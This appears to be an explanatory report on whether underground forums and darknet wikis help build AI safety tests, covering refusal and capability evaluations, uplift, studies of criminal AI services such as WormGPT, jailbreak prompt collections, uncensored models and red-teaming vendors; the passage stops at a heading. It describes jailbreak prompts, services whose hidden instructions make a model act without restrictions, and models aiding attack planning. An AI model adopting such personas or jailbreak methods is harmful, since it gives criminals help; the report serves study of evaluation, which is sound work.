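# Underground Forums and Darknet Wikis as Sources for Testing AI Model Safety

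## What are underground forums and darknet wikis, and what is a model safety test?

An underground forum is a discussion site where members trade or explain illegal goods, services and methods. A darknet wiki is a directory or set of guides that many people edit, on a part of the internet that people can reach only with anonymity software. People who test whether an AI model would help with a crime need some idea of what criminals ask for and what useful help would look like, and criminals have written a great deal about both on these sites. Few published tests appear to draw openly on darknet wikis. There is more research on underground forums, though much of it comes from people who were studying crime rather than AI models.

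### Where the sites are

The open web is whatever an ordinary browser and search engine can reach. The darknet consists of sites that need extra software, most often Tor, a network that passes each connection through several relays and encrypts it between them. Tor hides the locations of a site's server and its visitors from each other. Tor sites are also called "onion sites" because their addresses end in .onion.

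Most underground forums run on the open web rather than the darknet, according to *CrimeBB* (Pastrana, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), and police could trace them there and shut them down. *Crime VIP* (Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2026) distinguishes open forums, which anyone can read or join for free, from closed ones, which require an invitation or an entrance fee. The researchers took five years to copy a closed Russian-English forum through a single account, because reading too fast might have got the account banned. They also argue that studying only open forums gives a skewed picture, since beginners crowd into them and more serious criminals gather in closed ones. A tester who collects criminals' writing from an open forum may therefore get mostly beginners' posts.

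The darknet itself is smaller and less stable than its reputation suggests. There are roughly 800,000 onion domains, but Paju, Abdullah and Nurmi (2026), in *Measuring onion website discovery and Tor users' interests with honeypots*, warn against reading that as a count of websites: one site can have several domains, and some domains host other services entirely. When Boshmaf, Perera and colleagues (2022), in *Dizzy*, crawled onion sites at scale, they found that sites came and went quickly, and that the relatively few they could reach were often illicit and often similar to one another. Plenty of people have lawful reasons to be there. *How Do Tor Users Interact With Onion Services?* (2018) reports a survey of 517 people, in which 71% of those who used onion sites did so for the extra anonymity; interviewees mentioned receiving leaked documents for a whistleblowing site and sharing code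 in anonymous peer review. (The Tor Project advertised the survey on its own blog and Twitter account, so enthusiasts probably answered in disproportionate numbers.)

Darknet wikis exist because onion sites are hard to find. A new site stays private until its operator spreads the address, and Google is little use. The best-known wiki, the Hidden Wiki, was a directory that anyone could edit after registering. Its links supposedly led to money launderers, contract killers and much else, though people who have looked into the contract killers generally believe they are all scams. Hackers took the site over in March 2014, copies multiplied afterwards, and there is no longer an official version. A tester who cites "the Hidden Wiki" as the source of a question therefore has to specify which copy, and on what date.

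It's also unclear how many people use lists of links to find sites. Paju and colleagues placed links to decoy sites in a Tor search engine and on two public text-sharing pages, then counted how often visitors solved the puzzle that kept bots out. Visitors from the search engine solved all but two of the 17,056 puzzles counted. The study didn't test a wiki, though, and the text-sharing pages showed the links for only a day.

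### What people write there

A forum is divided into boards, each on one topic. A member starts a thread with a post, and others reply. Since everyone uses a pseudonym, members rely on reputation scores to decide whom to trust, and forums often have sections for settling disputes. Some boards are open only to members who have paid or who have posted enough.

Much of what researchers know about these posts comes from CrimeBB, an archive that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre at the University of Cambridge built with its own crawler. In 2018 it held about 48 million posts, more than four-fifths of them from one site, Hack Forums, according to *Automatically identifying the function and intent of posts in underground forums* (Caines, Pastrana and colleagues, 2018). It has since grown to over 129 million posts from 40 forums in six languages, with the oldest posts dating from 2002, according to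 *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, 2025). The forums include open-web and darknet sites, and their subjects range from malware to cheating at online games. The crawler saves text but only marks where images or attachments appeared. CrimeBB is a gated dataset, which means the Centre releases it only to people who apply and accept conditions.

Pankow and colleagues have noticed activity on the forums falling as people move to chat groups on Telegram and Discord. A test built on CrimeBB alone would therefore miss some recent discussions, and this gap is growing. The Centre now collects messages from chat groups too, in a separate dataset of 14 million messages from 1,521 channels.

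Caines and colleagues had three people label 2,200 posts from Hack Forums by type. Comments made up 71% of the labels, requests for information 20%, and offers of a product or service 6%. Tutorials, which a tester might most hope to find, accounted for 44 of the 6,751 labels, and that category included posts that only linked to a guide elsewhere. Nearly half the sample came from a beginners' board, so these proportions shouldn't be generalized to all forums. But they suggest that operational content, text specific enough to help someone carry out a harmful act, is a small part of an archive like this.

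A much larger count supports this. Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum*, classified the opening posts of about 121,000 threads from one forum's leaked database, which covered January 2015 to May 2016. About 26% were openly about crime, 30% were harmless (favourite films, feedback on someone's Photoshop work), and 41% were grey, meaning not clearly illegal but possibly useful to a criminal. These shares are approximate, because a language model did the sorting and matched the researchers' own labels on 83 of the 100 posts checked. Posts counted as crime-related may also be of little operational use. One of the paper's examples is a plea for help from someone who has the source code of a piece of malware and can't get it to compile.

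People also trade on these forums, and some of them cheat. Mischinger and colleagues describe sellers who give trusted members free samples in return for detailed reviews. On the forum they copied, trading boards have been the busiest since about 2013, and an arbitration board had grown to be the third busiest in 2025. They read this as an effort to keep the forum from becoming a market where buyers can't tell good products from bad and stop trusting anyone. Like those buyers, a tester reading an advertisement on such a site may be unable to tell whether the product is any good.

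### How a safety evaluation works

A safety evaluation tests whether, and how well, a model helps with harmful tasks. The tester writes many prompts, gives them to the model and records the outputs. A human expert or a second AI model then marks each output against an answer key, which is a set of reference answers or a rubric that gives points for each required step the output includes. Testers often run each prompt several times because a model can answer it differently on different runs. They then add up the marks into a score.

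The score might come from a refusal test, which measures whether the model declines harmful requests, or a capability test, which measures whether its help would be correct and useful. The two tests can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A refuses 80 out of 100 harmful requests and gets 15 of the other 20 right, while model B refuses only 60 and gets 4 of the other 40 right. Model A looks safer on a refusal test, even though it has produced 15 working answers and B has produced 4.

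The two tests also need different materials. Marking a refusal test only requires recognising a refusal. Some testers add a jailbreak prompt, an input written to make a model ignore its safety rules, to see whether the refusals hold up. A capability test needs someone who knows the right answer, which is a problem when that answer is dangerous to write down. Testers can instead use proxy questions, which measure knowledge close to a dangerous subject without asking for the dangerous part.

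### Four jobs for criminal material

In a hypothetical example, a forum user posts a five-step guide to riding a city's trams without paying, and forty people reply. A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot would help fare-dodgers could use this thread in four different ways.

A forum thread about fare-dodging could supply questions for the test. One reply reads "do they even check tickets after midnight??", and the tester can use that as a prompt, either word for word or tidied up. The test then contains a question a fare-dodger really asked. It doesn't matter for this purpose whether anyone on the forum knew the answer.

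It could supply the answer key, with a point for each of the five steps that appears in the model's output. Accuracy then matters a great deal. If the tram company moved its ticket machines last year, step three is out of date, and a model loses a point for giving the correct current step.

The thread could also inform the threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. After reading all forty replies, the tester might notice that the writers are mostly students acting alone, and that they understand the ticket machines but can't work out when the inspectors come. The tester would then focus the test on inspectors, without copying any text from the thread. A weakness of this approach is that the people who post may not resemble the people who don't. On the forum that Hoheisel and colleagues studied, only about one in nine of the users who posted ever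 started a thread.

The last job is to define the baseline, which is what a person could achieve without the model, using a stated set of other sources. Uplift is the improvement that the model adds:

uplift = chance of success with the model and the other sources − chance of success with the other sources alone

Suppose 40 out of 100 volunteers manage a free ride with the guide and the company's public map, and 45 out of another 100 manage it when they also have the chatbot. The uplift is 5 percentage points. If nobody has the guide, 10 succeed with only the map and 43 succeed with the map and the chatbot, so the uplift from the same model is 33 points. Which figure applies depends on whether the fare-dodgers in question would have found the guide. If it is in a closed forum with an entrance fee, it belongs in the baseline for someone who would pay the fee, but probably not for a bored teenager.

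### The dispute

The argument for using this material is that it makes tests more realistic. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) draw on posts and chat messages from CrimeBB. They argue that policy debate has fixed on scenarios in which advanced AI systems escape control and seize infrastructure, while the real threats from criminal use are rather different. The paper is about cybercrime, not test design, but the same reasoning applies to safety tests. Testers who invent their own requests may test for crimes that nobody is attempting and phrase the requests in ways that criminals don't.

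The part about words has some support. Pankow and colleagues describe forum posts as short, full of slang and often deliberately obscure, and say that language software trained on ordinary text handles them poorly. How much this matters seems to depend on the task. Jin, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *DarkBERT*, trained a language model on darknet pages and compared it with models trained on ordinary text. It scored about 94 out of 100 at sorting darknet pages by topic, one point better than the best of the others. The gap was wider at spotting the sites where ransomware gangs publish stolen data, where it scored 84 against 71. The second comparison used only 105 examples of such pages, and all of these models are tiny by current standards, so it's weak evidence about how well a present-day chatbot handles a badly spelled question.

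There are two objections to this. The first is that the material is poor, because forum members boast, guides go out of date, and some of the advertisements are frauds. The second is that copying the material is dangerous, because a test that contains a working guide is one more copy of that guide. A risk that comes from spreading true information is called an information hazard.

The more one objection applies to a post, the less the other does. A wrong tram guide does little harm when copied but is useless as an answer key, while a correct one makes a good answer key but gives everyone who downloads the test a guide to fare-dodging. This is less of a problem for the other three jobs, because a tester can borrow a question, learn who the fare-dodgers are, or establish that the guide is easy to find without reprinting the five steps.

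## What do evaluators take from criminal communities?

Evaluators mostly take test questions from criminal communities, but not many. One published study used prompts copied from criminals' advertisements as a test. Another examined underground forums to see what users wanted from AI models, but took its test questions from elsewhere. For answer keys and baselines, the evaluators discussed below relied on experts, software and public sources.

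No published evaluation is known to name a darknet wiki or forum guide as its source. This is only weak evidence that evaluators don't use such material, because they can use it without naming it, and companies that test models for AI developers publish little about where their prompts come from.

### Prompts from criminals' advertisements

The study that used criminals' prompts is about AI services that criminals sell to each other. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, searched five darknet markets and four underground forums with 145 keywords, and collected 13,353 listings from between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 of these turned out to advertise an AI service, and between them they advertised 14 services. (Malla is the researchers' abbreviation for a malicious application that runs on a language model.)

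Sellers often illustrate these advertisements with screenshots that show a prompt and the service's output. The researchers copied 45 prompts from the screenshots. Of these, 35 were requests for malicious code, five for phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, and five for phishing websites. The researchers used 31 of the 45 as a test. They left out 14 requests for code, nearly a third of all the prompts, because those didn't specify Python, C or C++, and they wanted software to check the results automatically.

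The 31 prompts show what sellers think customers want, which is some evidence of demand because sellers who guess wrong lose money. But sellers choose screenshots to make their products look good, so the prompts probably lean towards requests the service handled well, and customers may never have typed them. Some of the products may not have existed. The researchers paid for three services they never received, and another seller turned them away after they asked what the product could do.

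The researchers eventually obtained nine of the 14 services. They ran each prompt three times on each service and on each of 198 applications that people had made on two public hosting platforms, Poe and FlowGPT. The way they chose those 198 makes the scores hard to interpret. They started with 571 applications that looked suspicious, tried prompts from the same collection of 45 on them, and kept an application if at least one response in three was usable. This excluded any application that failed every time, so the 198 look more capable than suspicious applications in general.

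The test also reflects conditions in 2023. By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked, partly because OpenAI had withdrawn two models that three of the others depended on.

Jailbreak prompts mostly come from more ordinary places. Of the 182 that Lin and colleagues gathered, three came from services on underground sites and 179 from applications on the two public platforms. In *Do Anything Now*, an earlier and larger study, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, mostly outside the darknet, from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. They found 1,405 jailbreak prompts and identified 131 clusters of related prompts, which they call communities. They tested the jailbreak prompts by combining them with harmful questions based on 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy forbids.

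### Criminal subjects, general-purpose questions

Three of the four researchers who wrote *Malla* went on to study uncensored models, which lack working safeguards against harmful requests. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used software to identify 11,598 of them on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and analysed 32 listings about such models on three underground forums. They took their 55 test questions from CatQA, a general-purpose set based on the uses that AI companies prohibit, rather than from the forums or the 45 prompts in the earlier study. They picked five questions at random from each of CatQA's 11 categories of harm.

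CatQA was a sensible choice. The researchers' software had used models' descriptions and family trees to infer which ones were uncensored, and they needed to check a sample of its answers across many kinds of harm, while the 45 older prompts cover only malicious code and phishing. Of the 106 models they tested with CatQA questions, the 84 uncensored ones responded without refusing about 69% of the time, and the other 22 about 23% of the time.

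The scores are less useful as a guide to crime. CatQA gives political campaigning and tailored financial advice as much weight as malware, because AI companies restrict all three. The forum listings were mainly about erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking, yet the uncensored models responded least often to questions about adult content, about 40% of the time, compared with 89% for malware. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that these models were poorly suited to erotic role-play, one of their main uses. But CatQA's questions about adult content may not resemble what people ask for in role-play, or five questions may be too few for a reliable result.

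Other tests rely even less on criminal sources. LJ-Bench takes its 76 types of crime from Californian law, which defines each one and covers crimes that people don't tend to boast about on forums. But the law doesn't show how often people attempt these crimes or how they would phrase a request for help.

A tester can also have a language model write the material. According to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025), early safety tests mostly consisted of fixed sets of harmful scenarios, until the team behind a test called ToxiGen used a language model to produce up to 274,000 examples of harmful content. People copying prompts from screenshots by hand can't collect that many. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes a similar method that Amazon uses to test its Nova AI models. Human evaluators pick prompts that may lead a model to break Amazon's rules, a second model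 writes similar prompts, and the ones that succeed become examples for the next round. The variety of the generated prompts presumably depends a good deal on the ones that the humans picked at the start, so a few real requests from criminals might help a lot here.

A test that avoids criminal sources can still be unsafe to share. *SALAD-Bench* (2024) is a set of questions organised under a detailed classification of harms. Its developers give only authorised researchers access to its sensitive content, including the questions they strengthened with attacks.

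General-purpose sets also have the advantage of being widely used already. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared official AI services with "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer the same models. It used JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories of misuse, and a shortened version of another set, AdvBench, partly because they were so widely used. The aim was to find out whether two services behaved alike, and any reasonably varied set of harmful requests could reveal a difference, so it hardly mattered whether a criminal would really ask these questions.

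### Who writes the answers

None of these tests needed a criminal's answer. For the capability test in *Malla*, Lin and colleagues used software to do much of the marking. They checked whether the malicious code compiled and whether the phishing pages displayed in web browsers, and they scored the emails with a readability formula. These are weak checks, because code can compile without doing what the customer asked for, and a readable email may fool nobody. The researchers also did case studies of whether some of the code worked, and a study of whether people fell for the phishing material.

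Scoring the CatQA responses required even less knowledge of crime. Lin and colleagues used software to search for 227 phrases that signal a refusal, and two AI models to rate the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Responses from the uncensored models averaged a little over 4, and those from the others a little under 2.

Amazon got many of its answers from scientists. The consultancy Deloitte asked a Nova model 30 biology questions and judged the responses on scientific accuracy and how useful they would be to someone who wanted to do harm. The Gomes Group, a chemistry laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, asked about the hazard ratings of 362 common chemicals, using a standard American safety label as the answer key.

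Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) describe a later round of tests at Amazon in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. Experts chose 105 chemicals, some dangerous and some safe, and wrote questions about pictures of their structures. They wrote correct answers to the safe questions and rules for when the model should refuse the dangerous ones. The team also used proxy questions, including 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. In another set of 108 questions, the model had to correct a single mistake in a laboratory procedure.

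For hacking, the evaluators used 40 exercises in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by breaking a code or getting into a system. The answer key contains only the flags, which are no use to a criminal. The evaluators also had the model attack practice networks, and chose private exercises so that it couldn't have seen the solutions beforehand. A tester who relied on a forum guide couldn't be sure of this, because the guide might be in the model's training data.

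Any of this would be hard to replace with material from forums. Tutorials were a tiny fraction of the posts that Caines and colleagues labelled. Somebody still has to check that a tutorial is right, and an expert who knows enough to do that can often write the answer without it.

### Which crimes, and compared with what

Forums have more influence on which crimes evaluators test for. Lin and colleagues limited their study of criminal AI services to malicious code, phishing and scam websites because the services offered these. Across the 14 services and 198 public applications, 93% offered malicious code, 42% phishing emails and 17% scam websites. A tester could use these figures to decide how many questions to write about each.

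The figures are narrower than they look, though. Only the 14 services came from underground sites. The researchers found the other 198 applications using search terms taken from those services' advertisements, so they were likely to find similar products. They also looked only at markets for malicious code and similar products, not the drug trade, so the figures can't show whether drug dealers want help from AI models too.

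For weapons, Amazon built its threat models with experts. Nemesys Insights, a firm that assesses national security risks for technology companies, gave eight experts two scenarios about radiological and nuclear materials. Working in two teams, they wrote and refined plans that an attacker might follow in a six-hour planning cycle. Experts can think of a plan that nobody has posted on a forum, but they may know things that a real attacker wouldn't, and so overlook the step where he would get stuck.

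Amazon's baselines are less clear. A model crosses the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives a non-expert enough help, beyond "what is available through public tools or research", to reliably make and use such a weapon. This definition leaves unclear whether an open underground forum counts as public.

Nemesys ran an uplift study of Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 participants and concluded that the model was below the risk threshold. The study also found that the model helped participants with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack, and Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring in response. In their summary of the study, Krishna and colleagues don't list what participants without the model could consult, so it's unclear whether the baseline included forum guides. The size of the uplift may depend on whether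 it did.

### What threat-intelligence firms sell

Some firms claim to offer AI developers the contact with criminals that published tests mostly lack. They sell threat intelligence (information gathered by watching attackers) and use it in red teaming (attacking a client's model to find its faults). ActiveFence, now called Alice, is one of these firms. Both it and its client Amazon have published accounts of its work, which can be compared.

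Amazon uses red teams for a reason close to the argument for realism. Its staff think fixed test sets measure how a model handles requests that state their harmful purpose outright, and they wanted to test requests that hide it. In *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, Amazon credits ActiveFence with a team of more than 150 experts and over 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories. Some of the prompts tested whether Nova would produce harmful content, and others tested whether an attacker could manipulate it or extract sensitive information. Amazon also describes three other outside partners, and its own staff developed more than 300 attack techniques. Amazon doesn't say where ActiveFence's prompts came from.

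The vendor, Alice, makes grander claims. In *How Alice Helps Amazon Build Safer Models*, a post on the company's blog, Berger (2025) writes that Alice's red team played a "pivotal role" and cut the work from weeks to "mere hours", but later says "hours or days". Amazon's account of the red teaming gives no timings. In *Validate Model Safety and Benchmark Against Competitors for Responsible Deployment* (2026), Alice describes testing a more capable model, Nova Premier, and declares it safer than its competitors without naming them or giving any scores. The page includes praise from Rahul Gupta, a manager at Amazon, so Amazon evidently valued the work, but his remarks are about Nova's security in general and don't cover the comparison.

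None of this shows that criminal material gets into a test. Alice makes that claim in pieces, across other documents. In a press release, *Generative AI Is the New Attack Vector for Platforms* (2023), it claims "far-reaching access on the clear and dark web to threat actor communities". In an announcement of new investment, Alice (2026) describes a dataset called Rabbit Hole, built from nearly a decade of tracking fraud, extremism and other abuse, this time "across the open web". Eric Levine of Apax Digital, the lead investor, adds in the same announcement that "attacks observed in the wild seed the tests". On an undated product page, *Meet the world's most powerful adversarial intelligence engine*, Alice puts its collection at billions of samples but names no source for them.

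Amazon's published accounts don't confirm that posts from darknet forums were used as prompts for Nova, though these statements together might suggest it. Alice credits the prompts to its subject-matter experts in its own description of the Nova Premier work. Those experts may have read many forum posts, in which case the forums informed the threat model, and the prompts could be realistic without containing any text written by criminals.

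An investor has a strong incentive to praise the dataset, but a firm that did have accounts on closed forums might lose them by saying so. The vagueness therefore isn't much evidence either way.

The uncertainty extends beyond Amazon, because Alice says it works with eight of the ten leading AI developers and names Anthropic, Google and Cohere among its clients. If Alice does base its tests on attacks from criminal communities, private testers may be using far more of this material than published research suggests. Alice or a client could resolve this without identifying any forum by publishing how many of the prompts Alice's experts copied, how many they adapted and how many they wrote from scratch.

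## Do forums show how criminals use AI?

Forums show fairly well what ordinary cybercriminals try to do with AI and what they complain about. They are much worse at showing what the most capable criminals can do or how often anyone succeeds. This matters to testers writing threat models, who have to decide which attackers to consider and what help those attackers would want.

The largest study so far, by Hughes and colleagues, found that AI had caused little disruption to cybercrime up to the middle of 2026 and had mostly benefited people who could already program. Security companies that watch underground forums describe much faster change. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what they counted and when they counted it.

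### What the largest study found

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "AI", "model" and "vibe coding" (having an AI model write a program from plain-language requests, without paying much attention to the code). They kept the whole thread if any post in it matched. This gave them 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

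Far fewer threads are about AI than contain words like "model" and "prompt", which have other uses. Software sorted the threads into 122 topics, and none of the 11 topics about AI drew more than 100 threads in any month. The sorting was rough, though, and in a check on six boards devoted to AI, the software failed to assign 43.7% of the threads to any topic.

Two researchers then read about 3,200 threads. They chose 300 at random across forums and dates and another 300 from across the topics, and a language model picked out 2,603 that seemed to be about vibe coding. The threads the model picked were longer and more obviously relevant, but the researchers say they would have been "wholly misleading" on their own. Vibe coding was a small part of what members did with AI, and the other samples showed more common uses that were absent from the model's selection. A tester who asks a chatbot to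 find forum threads about AI and crime could easily miss common uses in the same way.

Forum members were very interested in "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safety rules and made for crime. But they mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners were using these products to learn or to build working tools. Beginners could already get ready-made scripts from other members.

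People with some skill got more out of ordinary chatbots. They used chatbots to write routine code and look up error messages, but still had to know enough to catch the chatbots' mistakes. Many of the most positive accounts were about lawful jobs or hobbies. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using an AI model to discover a new software vulnerability.

AI had made more difference to money-making schemes that were already heavily automated. Members used it to fill ad-funded websites with articles, run social media bots and write messages for romance scams. But members also complained that Google's AI summaries were taking visitors away from their websites, and some romance scammers thought they were losing victims to chatbots.

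Hughes and colleagues also concluded that the safety rules on mainstream models were working to some extent. After late 2024, members found jailbreak prompts harder to come by, and the ones they found usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues are otherwise quite hostile to the AI industry in the paper, so they probably didn't reach this conclusion out of sympathy.

Much of the argument depends on what the researchers didn't find. If AI had made it much easier to run a network of hijacked computers, they reason, somebody would be selling a tool or sharing a guide, as members did with earlier techniques. This is reasonable, but they interpret a lack of discussion differently elsewhere. Threads about automated article-writing peaked early and then declined, and the researchers suggest that members had worked out how to do it and no longer needed to discuss it. Both interpretations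 could be right, since discussion of article-writing peaked and discussion of using AI to run hijacked computers never did. But a decline in threads can mean either that criminals gave up on something or that it became routine.

The researchers later added data up to 10 July 2026. From January, many members began using Anthropic's model Claude for coding, much as programmers elsewhere did, and again mostly for general-purpose code. Beginners complained that they couldn't produce anything useful, and others finished projects but couldn't make money from them. There was also some discussion of using AI agents (programs that carry out a series of actions by themselves), mainly for dull administrative work. The researchers still saw no evidence of major disruption to hacking. They read only 575 threads for this part of the study. According to LBC's *Cybercriminals struggling to adopt AI in their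 work, research suggests*, the paper had passed peer review for a workshop in June 2026, so the reviewers can't have seen all of the later data.

### Three other pictures

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) covers a shorter period, January to July 2025, but includes some closed forums. The researchers worked with Flare, a threat-intelligence company that employs Paquette. They read summaries of the 12,707 threads that Flare's search tool returned and kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. They rated about 32% of these conversations as technically expert and 40% as low-level.

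The researchers reached a similar conclusion to Hughes and colleagues, although the forum members they studied were more skilled. Criminals' use of AI was still "experimental curiosity", and it looked more promising for scams than for malware. Members named 27 AI products made for crime, but 21 of these came up only once or twice. Flare, which supported the study, sells warnings about criminals, so the modest finding carries some extra weight.

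Dupont and colleagues excluded discussions of pornographic and non-consensual images because these came mainly from low-level forums and seemed peripheral to a study of how innovations spread among cybercriminals. Hughes and colleagues found people selling fake nude pictures as a service, and they consider harassment a more urgent concern than AI's effects on traditional cybercrime. A tester who read only the first study might leave image abuse out of the threat model.

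*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examines fraud on Dread, a large English-language forum on Tor. It covers 373,024 posts and comments from nine communities between February 2018 and January 2026, and groups the communities into six stages of a fraud, from learning technical skills to laundering the proceeds. AI terms appeared in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30% of the total, and 62% of these were in one community about hacking. The community about attacking banks had three mentions, the first 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the one about laundering had five, the first 27 months after the release.

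The paper's abstract claims that AI "saturates" the communities where members build up knowledge, which is a strong word when AI terms appear in about 1% of the hacking community's content. The delays are also less meaningful than they sound, because the bank and laundering communities are small, and small communities tend to mention anything later than large ones. If these two had mentioned AI as often as the communities that discuss fraud techniques, they would have mentioned it about 11 and 19 times instead of three and five. The gap is probably real, but a few more posts would close much of it. Dread also doesn't host transactions, so a launderer could use a chatbot every day and have no reason to mention it there.

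Figures from Bitsight, a security vendor, suggest more change, though the company has an interest in customers taking the threat seriously. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* reports that Bitsight tracked posts on 16 underground forums from February through August 2026. Discussion of AI rose 45%, and mentions of agents and some related techniques rose 67%. Mentions of ransomware fell 49%, though takedowns and moves to closed channels probably explain part of that. Mentions of branded criminal chatbots fell 8.7%.

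### Why they disagree

Bitsight's percentages measure growth, and the published account doesn't give the totals behind them. The 67% rise in mentions of agents could be from 100 to 167 or from 100,000 to 167,000. Discussion of AI could therefore be growing quickly on the forums Bitsight studied and still be a tiny share of the conversation, as it was on Dread.

The sources also cover different periods. Bitsight's figures start after the Dread data end, and more than six months after the last thread that Dupont and colleagues read. Hughes and colleagues saw members adopt Claude in large numbers from January 2026, so some of the disagreement may reflect change over time. Hughes and colleagues also asked a harder question than Bitsight did, because they wanted to know whether AI had changed the business of cybercrime, and people can talk about AI a great deal without that happening.

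Other vendors' counts are even harder to reconcile. Group-IB reports a 371% rise since 2019 in darknet forum posts with AI keywords, but the starting point was presumably low because 2019 was three years before ChatGPT. For 2025 it counted about 322,000 posts and replies on the abuse of AI. Another company, Flashpoint, found references to criminal AI toolkits in more than 22 million posts, nearly 70 times as many, for a report on the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026). Flashpoint also collects from encrypted channels, which accounts for some of the difference, but the two companies must be counting different things. Neither figure is much use for estimating how many criminals use AI.

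### People the forums miss

Hughes and colleagues used data from open forums. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) argues that debates on such forums about which model to use reflect "the lower-skill end of AI adoption". Flashpoint says much of the criminal tooling has disappeared from public view. This is hard to check, because an outsider would see the same thing if the tooling had never existed.

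The study by Dupont and colleagues is a partial check, since it did include closed forums and still found mostly experiments. One of these forums opened an AI section in March 2025 because members asked for it, which shows that skilled people were interested but not that they were getting results. The researchers warn that members of any forum may withhold their most valuable knowledge, partly to stay ahead of competitors and partly because they know that police and security companies are reading.

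Takedowns cause a different problem, because they push users to other forums. BreachForums supplied 27 of the 163 threads in that study. According to ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist* (2026), disruptions hit BreachForums throughout 2025, and many of its users went to DarkForums, a near copy. Repeating the study on the original 21 forums would probably turn up fewer threads about AI, even if the same people discussed it just as much.

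Radware's *From Hackers to Founders* (2026) describes many forums returning after a takedown with a new address, better security and more focused members. Researchers who can't get into the new version can no longer observe those members, just as the group becomes more relevant. The general move to Telegram and Discord has a similar effect, but more gradually.

### Words the searches miss

The figure of 0.30% is probably too low, although nobody knows by how much. Sundriyal and colleagues used 32 expressions, and their published list doesn't include the bare word "AI" or DeepSeek, a Chinese model that people can download and run themselves. DeepSeek was the second most popular legal AI tool in the threads that Dupont and colleagues read, appearing in 17 of the 61 that discussed such tools. Dupont and colleagues also quote a February 2025 post on Dread whose author claims to have written several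 malicious programs with DeepSeek, and the quoted words contain none of the 32 expressions.

Hughes and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their broad word list returned a lot of irrelevant material. This is usually the better mistake, since a researcher can discard an irrelevant thread but can't read one the search missed. Word lists also go out of date. A list made in 2023 contains none of the product names that criminals picked up in 2026, so a search using it could show a decline while criminals' use of AI was growing.

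The reliance on English makes this worse. Dread is an English-language forum. The search terms for CrimeBB were English words and product names, so a Russian thread that used only the Russian word for a neural network wouldn't have matched. The tool that Dupont and colleagues used accepts questions in plain language and can translate posts, which should help, but they warn that it may still miss slang, especially outside English. Help Net Security reports that members of Chinese- and Russian-language boards now rank models by how readily they comply with requests. Those rankings would be very useful to testers, but an English search might not find them.

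### Boasts and false advertising

Even a perfect sample of posts would contain a lot of exaggeration. Members gain status by seeming skilled, and someone with a method that works has good reasons not to share it. Hughes and colleagues quote a thread about using AI to create fake influencers, in which one member said that the few who succeed avoid attention, while some of the others pose as gurus.

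Forum posts can also understate how useful AI is, because experienced programmers may belittle it when it threatens their standing. One sceptic quoted by Dupont and colleagues admits that he is probably trying to protect his job. Some contributors may not be criminals, since security analysts pose as members and have to post regularly to avoid being found out. Members also complain that others use chatbots to write posts, so a count of posts about AI may include chatbot-written ones.

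Advertisements are a particular problem because they can misrepresent what is being sold. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and a group at ITMO University, also in Russia, studied a service advertised as a specialised AI for hackers. The Vedomosti newspaper report *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* identifies the service as WormGPT, the best-known name in this market. It ran on Mistral-7B, a small general-purpose model that anyone can download.

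Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* doesn't name the service but reports that the evidence came from leaked source code. The model had hidden instructions to act as an AI without restrictions, and it based its answers on public articles about cybersecurity. The sellers had promised viruses that rewrite their own code and automatic scanning for weak points in networks, but neither feature existed. More than 4,000 people had registered, and about 200 of them had paid.

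The finding applies to one service, and several have probably used the name WormGPT. Help Net Security mentions a breach of WormGPT earlier in 2026 that exposed about 19,000 users, which is hard to reconcile with 4,000 accounts. But the finding shows how a threat model could go wrong. WormGPT was the criminal AI product mentioned most often in the threads that Dupont and colleagues read, appearing in 13 of 50. The leaked code suggests an attacker with a small, ordinary model and a collection of public articles, whereas a tester who believed the advertisements would imagine one with a purpose-built malware writer. Testers can download the same model and see what it can do.

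Products like this might also make criminals too pessimistic about AI. If some of the 200 customers had never tried a better model, they may have told the forum that AI was useless.

In an interview for Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont proposed tracking the share of criminal products whose sellers claim to use AI, since sellers have no reason to hide it. He added that "advertising does not mean adoption". The share would be a reasonable guide to what sellers think will attract customers, but it wouldn't show that the products worked or that buyers could operate them. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found people selling access to AI models on the forums while other members asked for help with basic setup. Bitsight couldn't verify one seller's claim that an autonomous hacking tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines, a number taken from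 the seller's own dashboard.

### What testers can decide with this evidence

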